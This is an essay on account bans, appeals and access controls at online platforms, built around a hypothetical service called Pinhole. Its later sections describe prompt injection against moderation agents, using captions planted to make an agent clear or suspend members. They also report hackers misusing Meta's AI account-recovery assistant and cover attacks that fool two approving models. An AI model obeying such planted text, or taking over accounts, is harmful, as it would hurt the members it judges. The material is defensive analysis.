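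A restriction works best if it removes the feature that the user misused. Someone who insults strangers in the comments can lose the right to comment but keep posting photographs. Instagram's penalties often don't do this. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Its only penalty before a permanent ban is to block live broadcasting for a set time. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them never do. A user who posts abusive pictures may therefore notice no penalty until the account is banned. The Board suggested a read-only period instead, during which the user can view content but can't post.

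Some evidence also supports milder penalties. Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, a professional group for people who work on platform safety, wrote *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*. They point to strong evidence that users become less likely to break the rules again after a platform removes their posts. They recommend that platforms normally remove posts first, then try time-outs or the loss of a feature, and ban people only after that. They add that users are more likely to read an explanation of the rules if it comes with a temporary penalty.

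Some users will keep breaking the rules despite lesser penalties, and some offences are too serious to start with one. For example, a member who sells child abuse images should have their account disabled without a week's suspension first.

### How Discord's hold became a ban

Between May and July 2026, a software bug turned the mildest measure on the chat service Discord into the most severe one.

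Discord uses similarity matching to compare uploaded images with known harmful material. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) explains how such programs typically work. They turn the picture grey, shrink it, divide it into squares and record how bright each square is compared with its neighbours, which gives the image a fingerprint. This reduces a chessboard to little more than a regular pattern, so its fingerprint could plausibly resemble that of a very different image. Users reported being banned after posting chessboards, game textures and screenshots of Minecraft inventories, which show a player's belongings in rows of boxes.

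GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes much of Discord's explanation in a thread on X. According to the thread, when the software finds a match, it should pause the user's uploads while a member of the trust and safety team looks at the image. The bug banned the account instead. Staff still reviewed and cleared these accounts, but the bans stayed in place because the same bug stopped them from lifting automatically.

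Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its statement, plus 200 more over the following weekend. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the figures at about 8,000 and about 200. The difference between the totals, 8,400 and 8,200, matters little because all the figures are rounded. Contrary to the headlines, by his account only the 200 weekend bans involved grids, and the other 8,000 or so followed other harmless images.

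By Discord's account, staff reviewed the images and correctly judged that they did not warrant bans, but those decisions had no effect. Readers of the press coverage could easily conclude that Discord had skipped the human review. LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) attributed the bans to a technical error in the company's AI moderation tools. Windows Central, in *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban.

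Discord also said that staff always review flagged content "before any action is taken". This is inaccurate even when the system works as intended, because the software pauses uploads before anyone reviews the content.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue, records two separate failures caused by the bug. Holds acted as bans, and clearing an account didn't restore it. With only the first failure, users would have lost access until a reviewer cleared them. With only the second, they would have been unable to upload but could still have logged in, read their messages and complained. Together, the failures indefinitely banned people whom reviewers had found innocent.

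Approval records might not have prevented the first failure. A hold needs no approval, and the software may have been carrying out what looked like a valid hold request. Pinhole therefore handles holds in a separate part of the account service, which can pause uploads but has no permission to block sign-ins. A bug there could pause the wrong member's uploads, but it couldn't lock her out of her account.

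Suppose Pinhole's software only turns uploads back on when a reviewer clears a member. A member whom a bug has locked out still won't be able to log in. It would be safer for the account service to check every restriction on the account and remove any that no other open flag or valid approval supports. The reviewer's screen should show "restored" only after the service has confirmed that the member can log in.

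The 8,200 bans over about two months averaged roughly 130 a day, and that many complaints would be hard to notice among Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. A daily list of accounts that staff had cleared but the software still blocked would probably have revealed the problem in the first week.

Discord says it has now unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central reports that X users dispute this in a community note, a correction that users can attach to a post.

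### Meta's two routes to a permanent ban

Meta's rules provide two routes to a permanent ban, one slow and one immediate.

Meta's slower way of disabling an account is a strike system. When Meta removes a post, it may add a strike, depending on the context and how serious the violation was. It adds none for most violations more than 90 days old, and strikes expire after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta sets one threshold for ordinary strikes and another for severe ones, and disables an account that reaches either. The Oversight Board describes the threshold as automatic, which suggests that Meta disables the account based on the total alone, without anyone examining the account again.

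The immediate route to disabling an account is a single grave violation, which the Board calls "one and done". Examples include child sexual exploitation, credible threats of violence and some dealing in high-risk drugs. Meta told the Board that it assesses these cases individually, using factors such as the user's behaviour and recent activity. The Board considered these factors so broad that different reviewers could reach different results without good reason. It also found Meta's public pages unclear about how the two routes fit together. Two of these pages differ on whether a 30-day restriction on posting may follow five strikes or ten.

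A mistaken flag is more dangerous under rules that allow an immediate ban. A classifier usually has to be wrong several times before strikes close an account, but one harmless picture labelled as child exploitation could be enough to trigger an immediate ban. These rules therefore have the greatest need for a person to check the evidence before an account is disabled.

A human reviewer's judgement about one picture can also lead to a ban. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a review of such a case in December. Two users had reported an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. A reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules on dangerous organisations. Meta then removed the picture, gave the account a severe strike, limited its features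 and permanently disabled it. The account's owner didn't appeal.

The announcement doesn't make clear whether the reviewer decided on the ban or only on the picture. The ban may well have been justified, since the account's name contained a racial slur and the account had posted nothing except the profile picture. Meta argues that such a picture helps show the purpose of the whole account, whereas the same image in an ordinary post would only have led to the removal of that post. The distinction is reasonable, but it requires a judgement about the account. Pinhole would ask its reviewers separately whether the picture breaks the rule and whether to close the account.

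### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Board had asked Meta for years to let it examine bans. On 4 June 2026, it decided its first such case, a pilot Meta referred to it.

The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third made an unfounded sexual allegation about her. Meta didn't promptly review either threat. The journalist complained to people she knew at the company, who twice passed her complaints to internal teams. The first time, Meta removed the sexual allegation and added a strike. It didn't identify the threats until the second time, when it permanently disabled the account, which was close to the strike threshold but hadn't reached it.

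The Board upheld the ban because the threats were severe and credible. It also considered that earlier penalties hadn't changed the user's behavior. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But those restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, so they are weak evidence that he would have ignored a full suspension.

The Board agreed with the result but had concerns about due process, meaning fair treatment of the people affected. The delay had left the journalist in danger. It had also been unfair to the account holder, because Meta acted on several of his violations only during the later review. Acting sooner would have given him more chances to learn what he was doing wrong. The Board also objected that, for grave threats, Meta has no penalty between the ordinary strike system and a permanent ban. It suggested a long, fixed-term suspension for cases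 with mitigating factors.

The Board pointed out that a victim without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. Some banned users have also needed outside help to get their cases reviewed again. WMAR-2 News describes a tutor and a college student whom Meta wrongly accused of child exploitation violations, and who both regained their accounts after the station contacted the company.

A platform can provide that second look itself. If a Pinhole member reports a threat and a reviewer clears it, the member can object, and Pinhole treats the objection as a new flag for a different reviewer. The Board proposes dedicated channels for journalists and human rights defenders at high risk, and Skeadas and colleagues suggest using trusted flaggers to prioritise activists' and journalists' cases. These channels would help people already known to some organisation. Others, such as a woman whose former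 husband is threatening her, need an ordinary report button that leads to a prompt review.

More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had permanently disabled their accounts, or who thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation content. Like the cases that reached the press, these comments can't show how often Meta makes mistakes. The Board's charter doesn't authorize it to hear these users' own appeals.

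Meta had not formally responded to the decision when WMAR-2 News reported on it. In this pilot, the Board gave only general principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations, so Meta may not owe it a detailed answer. The station nevertheless said that Meta had 60 days to answer the Board's recommendations. Before the decision, Meta promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement whatever the Board decided. The Board left the ban in place, so Meta had to do little to keep that promise. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

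### What Meta reserves for people

In March 2026, while the Board was considering the case, Meta announced that it would rely more on AI for enforcement and less on outside moderation companies. Meta (2026) said people would still "play a key role" in some decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) used stronger wording for appeals, promising that expert teams would make the final decision.

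Neither announcement promises that a person will decide whether to ban an account. Software could therefore disable an account, and a person would see the case only if the user appealed. Most wrongly suspended users would then get no human review, as in the earlier example of 1,000 wrongful suspensions and 50 appeals.

Meta justifies this change by saying that the software makes fewer mistakes. It says that in early tests its new systems caught twice as many violations of the rules on adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, while reducing mistakes by more than 60%. It will move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology has consistently done better than its existing systems. If independent tests confirmed such figures, they would be a good reason to let software remove more posts, but a weaker reason to let it ban accounts, because bans also depend on who was using the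 account and whether a milder penalty would do.

Users who commented on the Board's case described appeals that seemed to involve no person. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Meta lists human decisions on appeals among the principles that aren't changing, which implies that people were already making them. It has also denied having a wider problem with mistaken bans.

These claims are hard to reconcile. A reviewer could reject an appeal within a minute if she were free, but that is probably rare at a company with billions of users. Software might also reject some appeals before they reach a reviewer, so that people make the final decision only on the rest. According to WMAR-2 News, Meta describes its account recovery process as AI-powered, so software has at least some part in it. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many appeals a person opened and how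 long reviewers spent on them. A comment by Levi Beers on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* asks for records that would make this possible by showing independent overseers what triggered each action, whether a person reviewed it and why a permanent ban was necessary.

Meta's cross-check programme lets it designate important accounts for human review before a decision takes effect. In October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for an enforcement error against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. The Board said it was unclear why Meta hadn't included No Kings accounts in cross-check. Any such list will miss people whose importance the company didn't foresee, and it doesn't help a tutor who needs Instagram to find pupils.

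### Review before a ban, and when to act first

Skeadas and colleagues would extend prior review to ordinary users. Ideally, they write, a platform would permanently ban an established account run by a person only after human review, and would offer an appeals process with clear time limits. Like Pinhole's spam exception, their proposal leaves out accounts that software creates in bulk. In their view, people earn the right to a careful procedure by investing effort in their accounts.

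Reviewers' limited time is a reason to allow some exception of this type. If Pinhole considers 40 permanent bans a day and two reviewers each spend three minutes on every case, this takes four of the 60 hours that its ten reviewers have for casework daily. Reviewing 4,000 spam accounts a day in the same way would take another 400 hours.

Deciding which accounts count as established is the harder problem. If Pinhole counted only accounts at least 30 days old, a classifier could disable a genuine newcomer's account on her third day. Spammers could also open accounts and wait a month, or buy old ones. Pinhole's exception covers only new scripted batches, so a newcomer who joined on her own gets the same review as everyone else, though this takes some extra work.

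The strongest argument against prior review is that some victims can't wait for it. If a man is sending threats to a 13-year-old through direct messages, any delay gives him time to send more. But the platform rarely has to ban him permanently right away. Pinhole can immediately place a hold that hides the threats and pauses his messages and uploads. A reviewer on duty can then approve a 24-hour suspension in a few minutes, and two reviewers can decide on a permanent ban the next day. Reviewers still approve each step that takes away his account. Skeadas and colleagues also accept temporary restrictions during a review, provided the platform weighs the rights and risks on both sides.

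The journalist in the Board's case would have benefited from faster review, but not from a power to ban first. Meta could already disable the account for a single threat, but for a long time it didn't review the posts that contained the threats.

### A new reviewer and new evidence

An appeal gives the platform a chance to correct a ban only if the second review differs from the first. The Board's principles make this point about software. A platform that runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs has little reason to expect a different result.

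A new reviewer may also repeat the first reviewer's mistake. Suppose thieves take over 40 Pinhole accounts and use them to sell counterfeit watches. A reviewer sees the advertisements and suspends all 40 accounts, and the owners appeal. If the appeal reviewer sees only the advertisements, she'll reject every appeal, because the posts do break the rules. If she also sees the sign-in history, she might find that 36 of the accounts had a new device and a new password on the day before the first advertisement. She can restore those and ask the other four owners for more information.

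The member often has evidence that the platform lacks. The Board recommends letting users give written reasons, and suggests offering labels for exceptions in the rules, such as "it's satire". To respond, a banned member needs to know which post and which rule are at issue, and to be able to see that information without logging in. Pinhole sends her a private link that opens only her case.

The appeal reviewer has to know something about the first decision, because without it there would be no appeal. Pinhole hides the first reviewer's reason, just as it hides a classifier's score, until the appeal reviewer has written down her own conclusion. If she disagrees with the first reviewer, she then has to answer that reason, which protects victims from careless restorations.

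Appeals also have to be quick. If they wait ten days in a queue, a member suspended for seven days serves the whole penalty before anyone reads her appeal. Winning would then only remove the strike. Pinhole aims to decide these appeals within two days. If it hasn't decided after three, it restores the account until it does, unless a reviewer has found a risk to somebody's safety.

### Who may restore an account

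At Pinhole, one appeal reviewer who is new to the case can overturn a ban, even if two people approved it, because the platform can suspend the account again if the reviewer is wrong. But if the ban followed a credible threat, wrongly restoring the account could endanger someone, so a second appeal reviewer must also agree.

Support workers can't restore accounts, but they need a way to pass a case to someone who can. Some commenters on the Board's case had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support agents, but still got no meaningful help. At Pinhole, a support worker can send an overlooked appeal to an appeal reviewer through a queue that the press office must also use. Pinhole can then see which mistakes it found only because a journalist called, and look for others like them.

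A successful appeal can fully undo a ban only if the platform has kept the member's photographs, list of followers and other data. While a member can still appeal, Pinhole deletes only material that it may not lawfully keep. Several people told the Board that they couldn't download their content after a ban. A platform could usually allow downloads even if the ban was correct, because a person who broke the rules may still have ten years of family pictures on the account.

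### How a ban spreads to linked accounts

Platforms often disable a banned user's other accounts, because the user could otherwise carry on from those. The suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first. In the Board's case, Meta disabled other accounts linked to the man who had threatened the journalist, two of which had also posted about her.

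Disabling linked accounts multiplies mistakes. Suppose Pinhole permanently bans 1,000 members a year and 2% of the bans are wrong. If each member has two other accounts linked to the banned one and Pinhole disables those automatically, 20 wrong bans lock 60 accounts. Some of the extra 40 may belong to other people. A shared tablet can link a mother's account to her son's, and a shared internet connection can link everyone in a student hall. In another comment on the Oversight Board's portal, a user reports losing a Threads account together with an Instagram account held for more than 15 years, after copyright complaints.

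Pinhole treats a link between two accounts as a flag. It opens a case for the second account, and a reviewer checks who uses that account and what it has posted. A matching phone number is fairly good evidence of a common owner, but a matching internet address is poor evidence. If one person is clearly using five accounts to threaten somebody, the reviewers can examine all five together, but each account needs its own approval record. The son who borrowed his mother's tablet keeps his account unless a reviewer finds a separate reason to close it.

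When an appeal succeeds, the account service follows the links in the other direction and reopens every account it closed because of the original ban. It also has to cancel any penalty for ban evasion, which means opening a new account after a ban. Some of the people who wrote to the Board had lost a second account for this reason. If the first ban was a mistake, opening a new account should not count as evasion. But a system that stores the two bans as separate cases could restore the old account and leave the new one closed, with a violation on the member's record that counts against her next time.

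## Staff, stolen credentials and AI agents with too much access

Pinhole's rules on bans and appeals depend on everyone who acts against a member going through the review tool. A support worker who can reset logins can bypass it by giving a stranger control of a member's account. The member then loses her account just as she would if two reviewers had banned her. The support worker has in effect disabled the account, although Pinhole's permission tables give him only the power to flag.

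This doesn't appear in the tables because they leave out account recovery, the process of getting a locked-out member back into her account. Pinhole has to add it to the tables and then check what each set of credentials (the passwords and keys that prove who is making a request) gives access to in practice.

### The worker who deactivated Donald Trump's account

On 2 November 2017, President Trump's personal Twitter account went offline for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then announced that a customer-support employee had deactivated it on their last day at work, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017).

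Later that month a former contract worker, Bahtiyar Duysak, came forward in an interview with TechCrunch. Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump’s Account* (2017) gives his version. Near the end of his final shift, he received an alert that somebody had reported the account for an unspecified violation. He started the deactivation, and the account went offline some hours later. He said, "I didn't do anything which I wasn't authorized to do."

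He misused the power to disable. A user's report is only a flag, and by his account one contractor turned it into a deactivation without anyone else's approval. Neither he nor TechCrunch explained the delay of several hours, which would have given a second person plenty of time to review the case.

Twitter confirmed that a support employee caused the outage, but it wouldn't confirm that the employee was Duysak. His motive is also unclear. He called the deactivation a mistake and said he never thought the account would go down, but he also described it as a chance he decided to take. A second approver could have stopped the deactivation whether or not he intended it.

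### Bribes and account recovery at Meta

In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year. SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022) says Meta accused them of improperly taking over users' accounts, in some cases allegedly for bribes. They included security guards at Meta's offices, who had access to Oops (Online Operations), an internal channel staff could use to help friends, relatives and public figures recover their accounts.

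These workers allegedly misused the power to restore access. Restoring an account to the wrong person locks out its owner. Oops had a second stage, in which a team at Meta received the requests and decided which to handle first, according to Techzine. But the process probably lacked an independent check that the person asking for the account owned it. If the team saw only what the worker had typed, a bribed worker could supply both the request and the evidence for it.

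Meta has accused its own workers of the thefts, and the bribes, reportedly of thousands of dollars, are also alleged. Engadget's *Meta reportedly fired staff for hijacking Facebook and Instagram accounts* adds that the Journal interviewed companies that openly charge users for access to insiders who will retrieve accounts. Their customers may well include people with a genuine claim who got no answer from the official process. Slow appeals therefore give a platform's staff more opportunities to take bribes.

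### The Twitter break-in of July 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers used stolen staff credentials to take over prominent Twitter accounts, including Barack Obama's and Joe Biden's, and advertise a bitcoin scam. They stole more than $118,000. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) says they targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36.

The attackers got into Twitter's systems by phoning employees and pretending to be from the company's IT department. Some of the first employees they deceived had no access to the account tools, but the attackers used those employees' logins to read about Twitter's internal processes. They then used what they learned to deceive colleagues who did have access.

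Twitter staff used the same tools to help users with their accounts, review content and respond to reports. Two former employees said that more than 1,000 employees and contractors could change account settings and give other people control of accounts (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020, *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*). Twitter declined to comment on the number, but New York's financial regulator later confirmed it, as quoted in The Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues*.

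The Department of Financial Services investigated partly because the attackers had hijacked the accounts of cryptocurrency companies it supervised. It found that Twitter lacked adequate access controls and security monitoring (Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (2020)). Twitter had also been without a chief information security officer since December 2019. The department called the attackers unsophisticated (National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* (2020)), and one of them was 17.

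The risk of an attacker tricking someone with access depends heavily on how many people have it. If one employee in a hundred would fall for a convincing call, a group of 1,000 contains about ten such people, while a group of 30 has a 26% chance of containing any. If each change needs one person from each of two separate teams of 30, attackers must find a victim in both teams, and the chance that both contain one is about 7%. This assumes that the teams are equally careful and that nobody can approve for both.

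After the attack, Twitter sharply restricted access to the tools. It warned that it would be slower to deal with account problems and reported tweets, so the restrictions also hurt people who were reporting abuse.

### Why a moderation agent is easy to misuse

An attacker may be able to persuade an AI agent to use its credentials for him, without needing to steal them. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority to do something that person has no authority to do.

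Moderation agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection because they read text by the people they judge. A large language model (LLM) receives its instructions and the text it is examining in the same form, so it can mistake part of that text for instructions. A member could hide a sentence in a caption that leads the agent to clear him, or post a comment under a rival's photograph that leads the agent to suspend her. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs".

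Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in any one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation". At Pinhole the rule would work out like this:

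| Agent's task | Untrusted text | Sensitive access | Can act | May it work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise posts and sign-in history for a reviewer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visit the website named in a reported post, from an isolated computer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change notification settings on instructions that only staff can write | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read reported posts and suspend accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

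The agent in the last row has all three properties even if it never sees a private message, because the account service is a sensitive system. A moderation agent can hardly avoid reading untrusted text, so in practice the rule means it shouldn't be able to ban anyone without supervision.

Raising a flag is strictly speaking a change, but Pinhole lets its own agent do it because a reviewer examines each flag before it affects the member.

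Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes and that a person may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning. The rule also doesn't stop planted text from distorting a read-only agent's summary, which is one more reason for the reviewer to open the original posts.

### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. By early June, several news outlets had reported that hackers had used it to take over Instagram accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that they took over the Obama White House's dormant account and used it to post AI-generated images.

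Meta confirmed the main facts in letters to state authorities. According to its *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, outsiders had exploited a weakness in an AI-assisted account recovery tool. The tool didn't properly check that the person asking for access owned the account, so it could give strangers access. Meta discovered the weakness on 31 May, switched the tool off the same day and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back, and to examine similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

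Meta reported 20,225 affected people to Maine. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. The count of 20,225 is an upper limit, because some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. According to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, The New York Times put the number of affected users at around 34,000, of whom hackers compromised about 20,000.

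It's also unclear exactly when the danger ended. A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing access the next day. Those users may have noticed earlier thefts late, or the fix may have been incomplete.

Press reports generally describe hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta disputes this, saying that the AI tool worked as intended and that the bug was in "a separate code path". If so, a model that was harder to trick would not have prevented the thefts. The system that changes logins has to check who owns the account itself, whatever request the assistant sends.

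The assistant seems to have had all three properties in the rule Meta had published seven months earlier: it took requests from strangers, was connected to the recovery system, and could change who controlled an account. The ownership check was presumably the "reliable means of validation", and when it failed, no employee appears to have reviewed the request before it took effect. Meta's promise that people decide appeals against disabled accounts didn't cover requests for a new password.

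According to Meta, the strangers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Two-factor authentication is the two-key lock that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It protected the owners who had turned it on because the second key did not depend on the check that had failed.

### Separate credentials and read-only access

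Pinhole gives a person who works in both review and support two logins. The review login can't recover accounts and the support login can't approve sanctions, so a thief who steals one login can't do both. If ten people switch logins 20 times a day and each switch takes 30 seconds, Pinhole loses about 100 minutes of work a day. Some of them will also use the same password for both logins, which removes most of the benefit.

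An AI agent that assesses content gets credentials that let it read one case and save a draft. The drawback is that a person has to act on every draft. An agent that sees one case at a time will also miss patterns, such as 20 accounts selling the same fake watch, so Pinhole uses its detection programs to find them.

Read-only access can still do harm. Menn and colleagues mention a Twitter employee whom prosecutors had accused of searching user records for the Saudi government. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by The Information that one of Meta's in-house AI agents had exposed sensitive user data to people without authorisation. Pinhole therefore opens a member's private data only to someone working on her case, and only until the case ends.

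Valid credentials also don't prove that a particular action is allowed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, advises security teams to verify who an agent is acting for. When Pinhole's agent requests a member's sign-in history, the data service checks which reviewer the agent is working for and whether that reviewer has the case open.

### Hourly limits and prominent accounts

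A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case can approve at most 20 suspensions an hour. If Pinhole limits each login to 30 an hour, careful reviewers won't be affected, but a thief with a script can no longer suspend thousands of members an hour. Reaching the limit should also alert somebody. Menn and colleagues report that Twitter had improved its logging before the 2020 attack, but logs alone mostly help investigators afterwards, while alarms or constant reviews can stop an attack in progress.

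During an emergency, such as a coordinated wave of threats, the limit could stop reviewers from working fast enough, so a second manager can raise it for an hour. Pinhole also sets a separate, much higher limit for batches of scripted spam accounts.

Limits do little against slow or selective attacks. If all 20,225 Instagram accounts were stolen, the thieves took about 460 a day on average, which might not stand out on such a large service. In 2017, a single deactivation was enough to take a president's account offline.

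Requiring two people makes more sense for prominent accounts. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, told Menn and colleagues that changes to key settings should need at least two people if an account has more than 10,000 followers. After the 2017 incident, Twitter limited access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group, which may explain why the attackers in 2020 took over Biden's account but not Trump's.

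Suppose 4,000 of Pinhole's two million members have that many followers, and 1% of them need a login or email change each month. Checking those 40 requests a second time, at five minutes each, would take less than three and a half hours a month. Delay is the more serious problem when a thief is already posting from a famous account at 3 a.m., so Pinhole lets one employee pause the account's posts immediately but requires two to change who controls it.

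Follower counts are a crude measure of who needs protection. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may have only 40 followers, but she could be in serious danger if he bribes someone for access to her account. Pinhole lets any member ask for the two-person rule and warns them that recovering a lost password will then take longer.

### Emergency access

Sometimes the normal procedure is too slow or has broken down. If the approval system fails while somebody is broadcasting an attack live, an engineer needs a way around it. Pinhole keeps a set of emergency credentials for this. When someone uses them, managers in two departments are notified immediately, and the credentials expire after two hours.

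Somebody from another team reviews every action the next working day. If the engineer has disabled an account, Pinhole restores it after 24 hours unless reviewers have approved the sanction in the usual way. Without this limit, an employee could use a short emergency to impose a permanent ban.

The two-hour expiry can be inconvenient, because an engineer handling a longer incident has to stop and ask for an extension. The review also takes time, and it can become a formality if emergencies are frequent. An engineer who uses the credentials every week is probably avoiding a slow procedure, which Pinhole should fix.

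Emergency measures should be easy to reverse where possible. During the 2020 attack, Twitter stopped many accounts from tweeting or changing their passwords, and locked others whose passwords had recently changed. Most of the people affected had done nothing wrong, but these measures were in effect holds. Twitter let many of the accounts tweet again the same evening and reopened most of the locked ones within three days.

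### A second AI model as the approver

A platform short of staff may want one AI model to propose a ban and another to approve it. Meta's rule could allow this because it accepts means of validation other than a person. However, Meta prefers human approval and conventional software safeguards, and says it is researching agents that oversee other agents.

Two models can make the same mistakes, as two reviewers did with the replica guns. Suppose the first model proposes banning 100 innocent members, and 70 of those mistakes come from badly labelled examples used to train both models. The second would probably approve about 70 of the bans, and the log would show two approvals for each.

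Shared input is an even bigger problem when someone is attacking the system. If both models read the same comment, text that misleads one may mislead the other, and an attacker can keep rewriting it until it misleads both. Giving the second model only the first one's summary doesn't solve this, because the planted text may already have shaped the summary. The second model also couldn't detect what the summary left out.

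Human reviewers share these weaknesses to some extent. A tired reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is no more independent than a second model, and a good model might catch mistakes she would miss. But she can open the original photograph, ask the member a question or consult a colleague, and nobody can take control of her login by planting a sentence in a caption.

A second model from a different developer, trained on different data, would make fewer of the same mistakes as the first. It could also work from facts that the member can't write, such as sign-in times, instead of her posts. Even then, Pinhole lets the second model object to a ban but not approve one. If it objects, the case goes to a reviewer who hasn't seen it. An attacker who fools the second model can therefore delay a justified ban but can't use the model to get an innocent member banned.

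## Testing whether the separation holds

Pinhole's written rules don't prove that its software follows them. Discord also intended its software only to pause uploads, but a bug caused it to ban thousands of people. An auditor or product owner therefore has to compare the design with what has happened to real accounts, then test the parts that the records can't show.

### Five searches that should find nothing

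An auditor can turn each of Pinhole's five rules into a search for cases that break it:

| Problem | Start with | Keep any where |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled without approval | Every account that can't sign in | No approval for that sanction came first, or the approver also raised the flag |
| Hold without an end | Every hold now in force | The end time has passed or is missing, or software renewed the hold |
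| Cleared but still restricted | Every case that a reviewer cleared more than an hour ago | A pause, strike, block-list entry or other effect of that flag is still active |
| Report without its own approval | Every report sent to an outside body | Nobody approved the report itself, even if somebody approved a ban |
| Same person twice | Every appeal with a decision | The appeal reviewer also approved the sanction |

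The first search has to leave out accounts that members closed themselves and accounts that Pinhole closed under its spam exception. The auditor should check separately that the spam closures met the exception's conditions.

The second search misses a chain of short holds. Suppose the classifier pauses a member's uploads for 48 hours, the hold expires, and the classifier then flags another photograph and pauses them again. She could be unable to post for a month even though every hold ended on time. Pinhole should therefore also add up the hours each account has spent on hold in the past 30 days.

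The last search has to compare people, because some Pinhole staff have two logins. It should also follow linked cases, or it will miss a reviewer who approved a strike and later heard the appeal against the resulting suspension.

The search for cleared accounts would have exposed the Discord bans. In outline, it works like this:

```
for each case cleared more than one hour ago:
    if the account in that case cannot sign in
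    and no other valid approval explains why:
        list the account, the case and the time it was cleared
```

The search for cleared accounts that are still blocked needs the time of each clearance, the valid approvals for each account, and the sign-in system's own list of blocked accounts. That list matters most because Discord's moderation records may have shown only a pause that had ended, so a search of those records alone could have found nothing wrong while the members were still locked out. The search for unapproved bans could have found the same accounts earlier, before anyone had cleared them.

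### Missing, empty and false records

A search that finds nothing proves little if the records are incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) discusses how to check promises such as "a person approves every external email". Before looking at any records, the auditor and the company must agree on which version of the policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would decide it and who writes them, and what result would count as a breach.

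Pinhole's promise would then become something like "from 1 to 31 March, every account disabled outside the spam exception had an earlier approval from someone who had not raised the flag". One ban without an approval contradicts this if the approval log is complete for the relevant time. To support the promise, the auditor also needs evidence that the records include every ban. If a storage fault has destroyed an hour of approvals, she can't tell whether somebody approved the bans in that hour. She should call those cases undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure.

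Companies often offer signed logs as proof. A signature can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the software recorded every action. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent's own software kept a log, with each entry containing a hash of the one before it to make later edits visible. The hashes revealed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had planted, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

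Pinhole therefore compares the account service's log with the log of the sign-in system, which a different team runs. It looks for accounts blocked without an approval, which may be wrongful bans, and for approvals with no blocked account, which may mean that a dangerous member is still active.

A record can also exist without containing anything useful. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, found that an automatic check of one record format accepted a record with no claim, rule or route of appeal. Brandes also examined 25 real statements of reasons from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and one had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. A language model did the first assessment and Brandes checked it, so 18 is only a rough count. Pinhole can search for blank reasons and for the same sentence pasted into hundreds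 of cases, but somebody still has to read a sample.

False records are harder to find. Brandes rewrote the record of a disputed decision to make it look unanimous, and the altered record passed every automatic check. Only a record from another source could expose the change. At Pinhole, the image server logs who opens each photograph, so an auditor can look for approvals by reviewers who never opened the photograph. The auditor can't tell from the log whether reviewers who did open it paid attention to it.

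### Seeded cases

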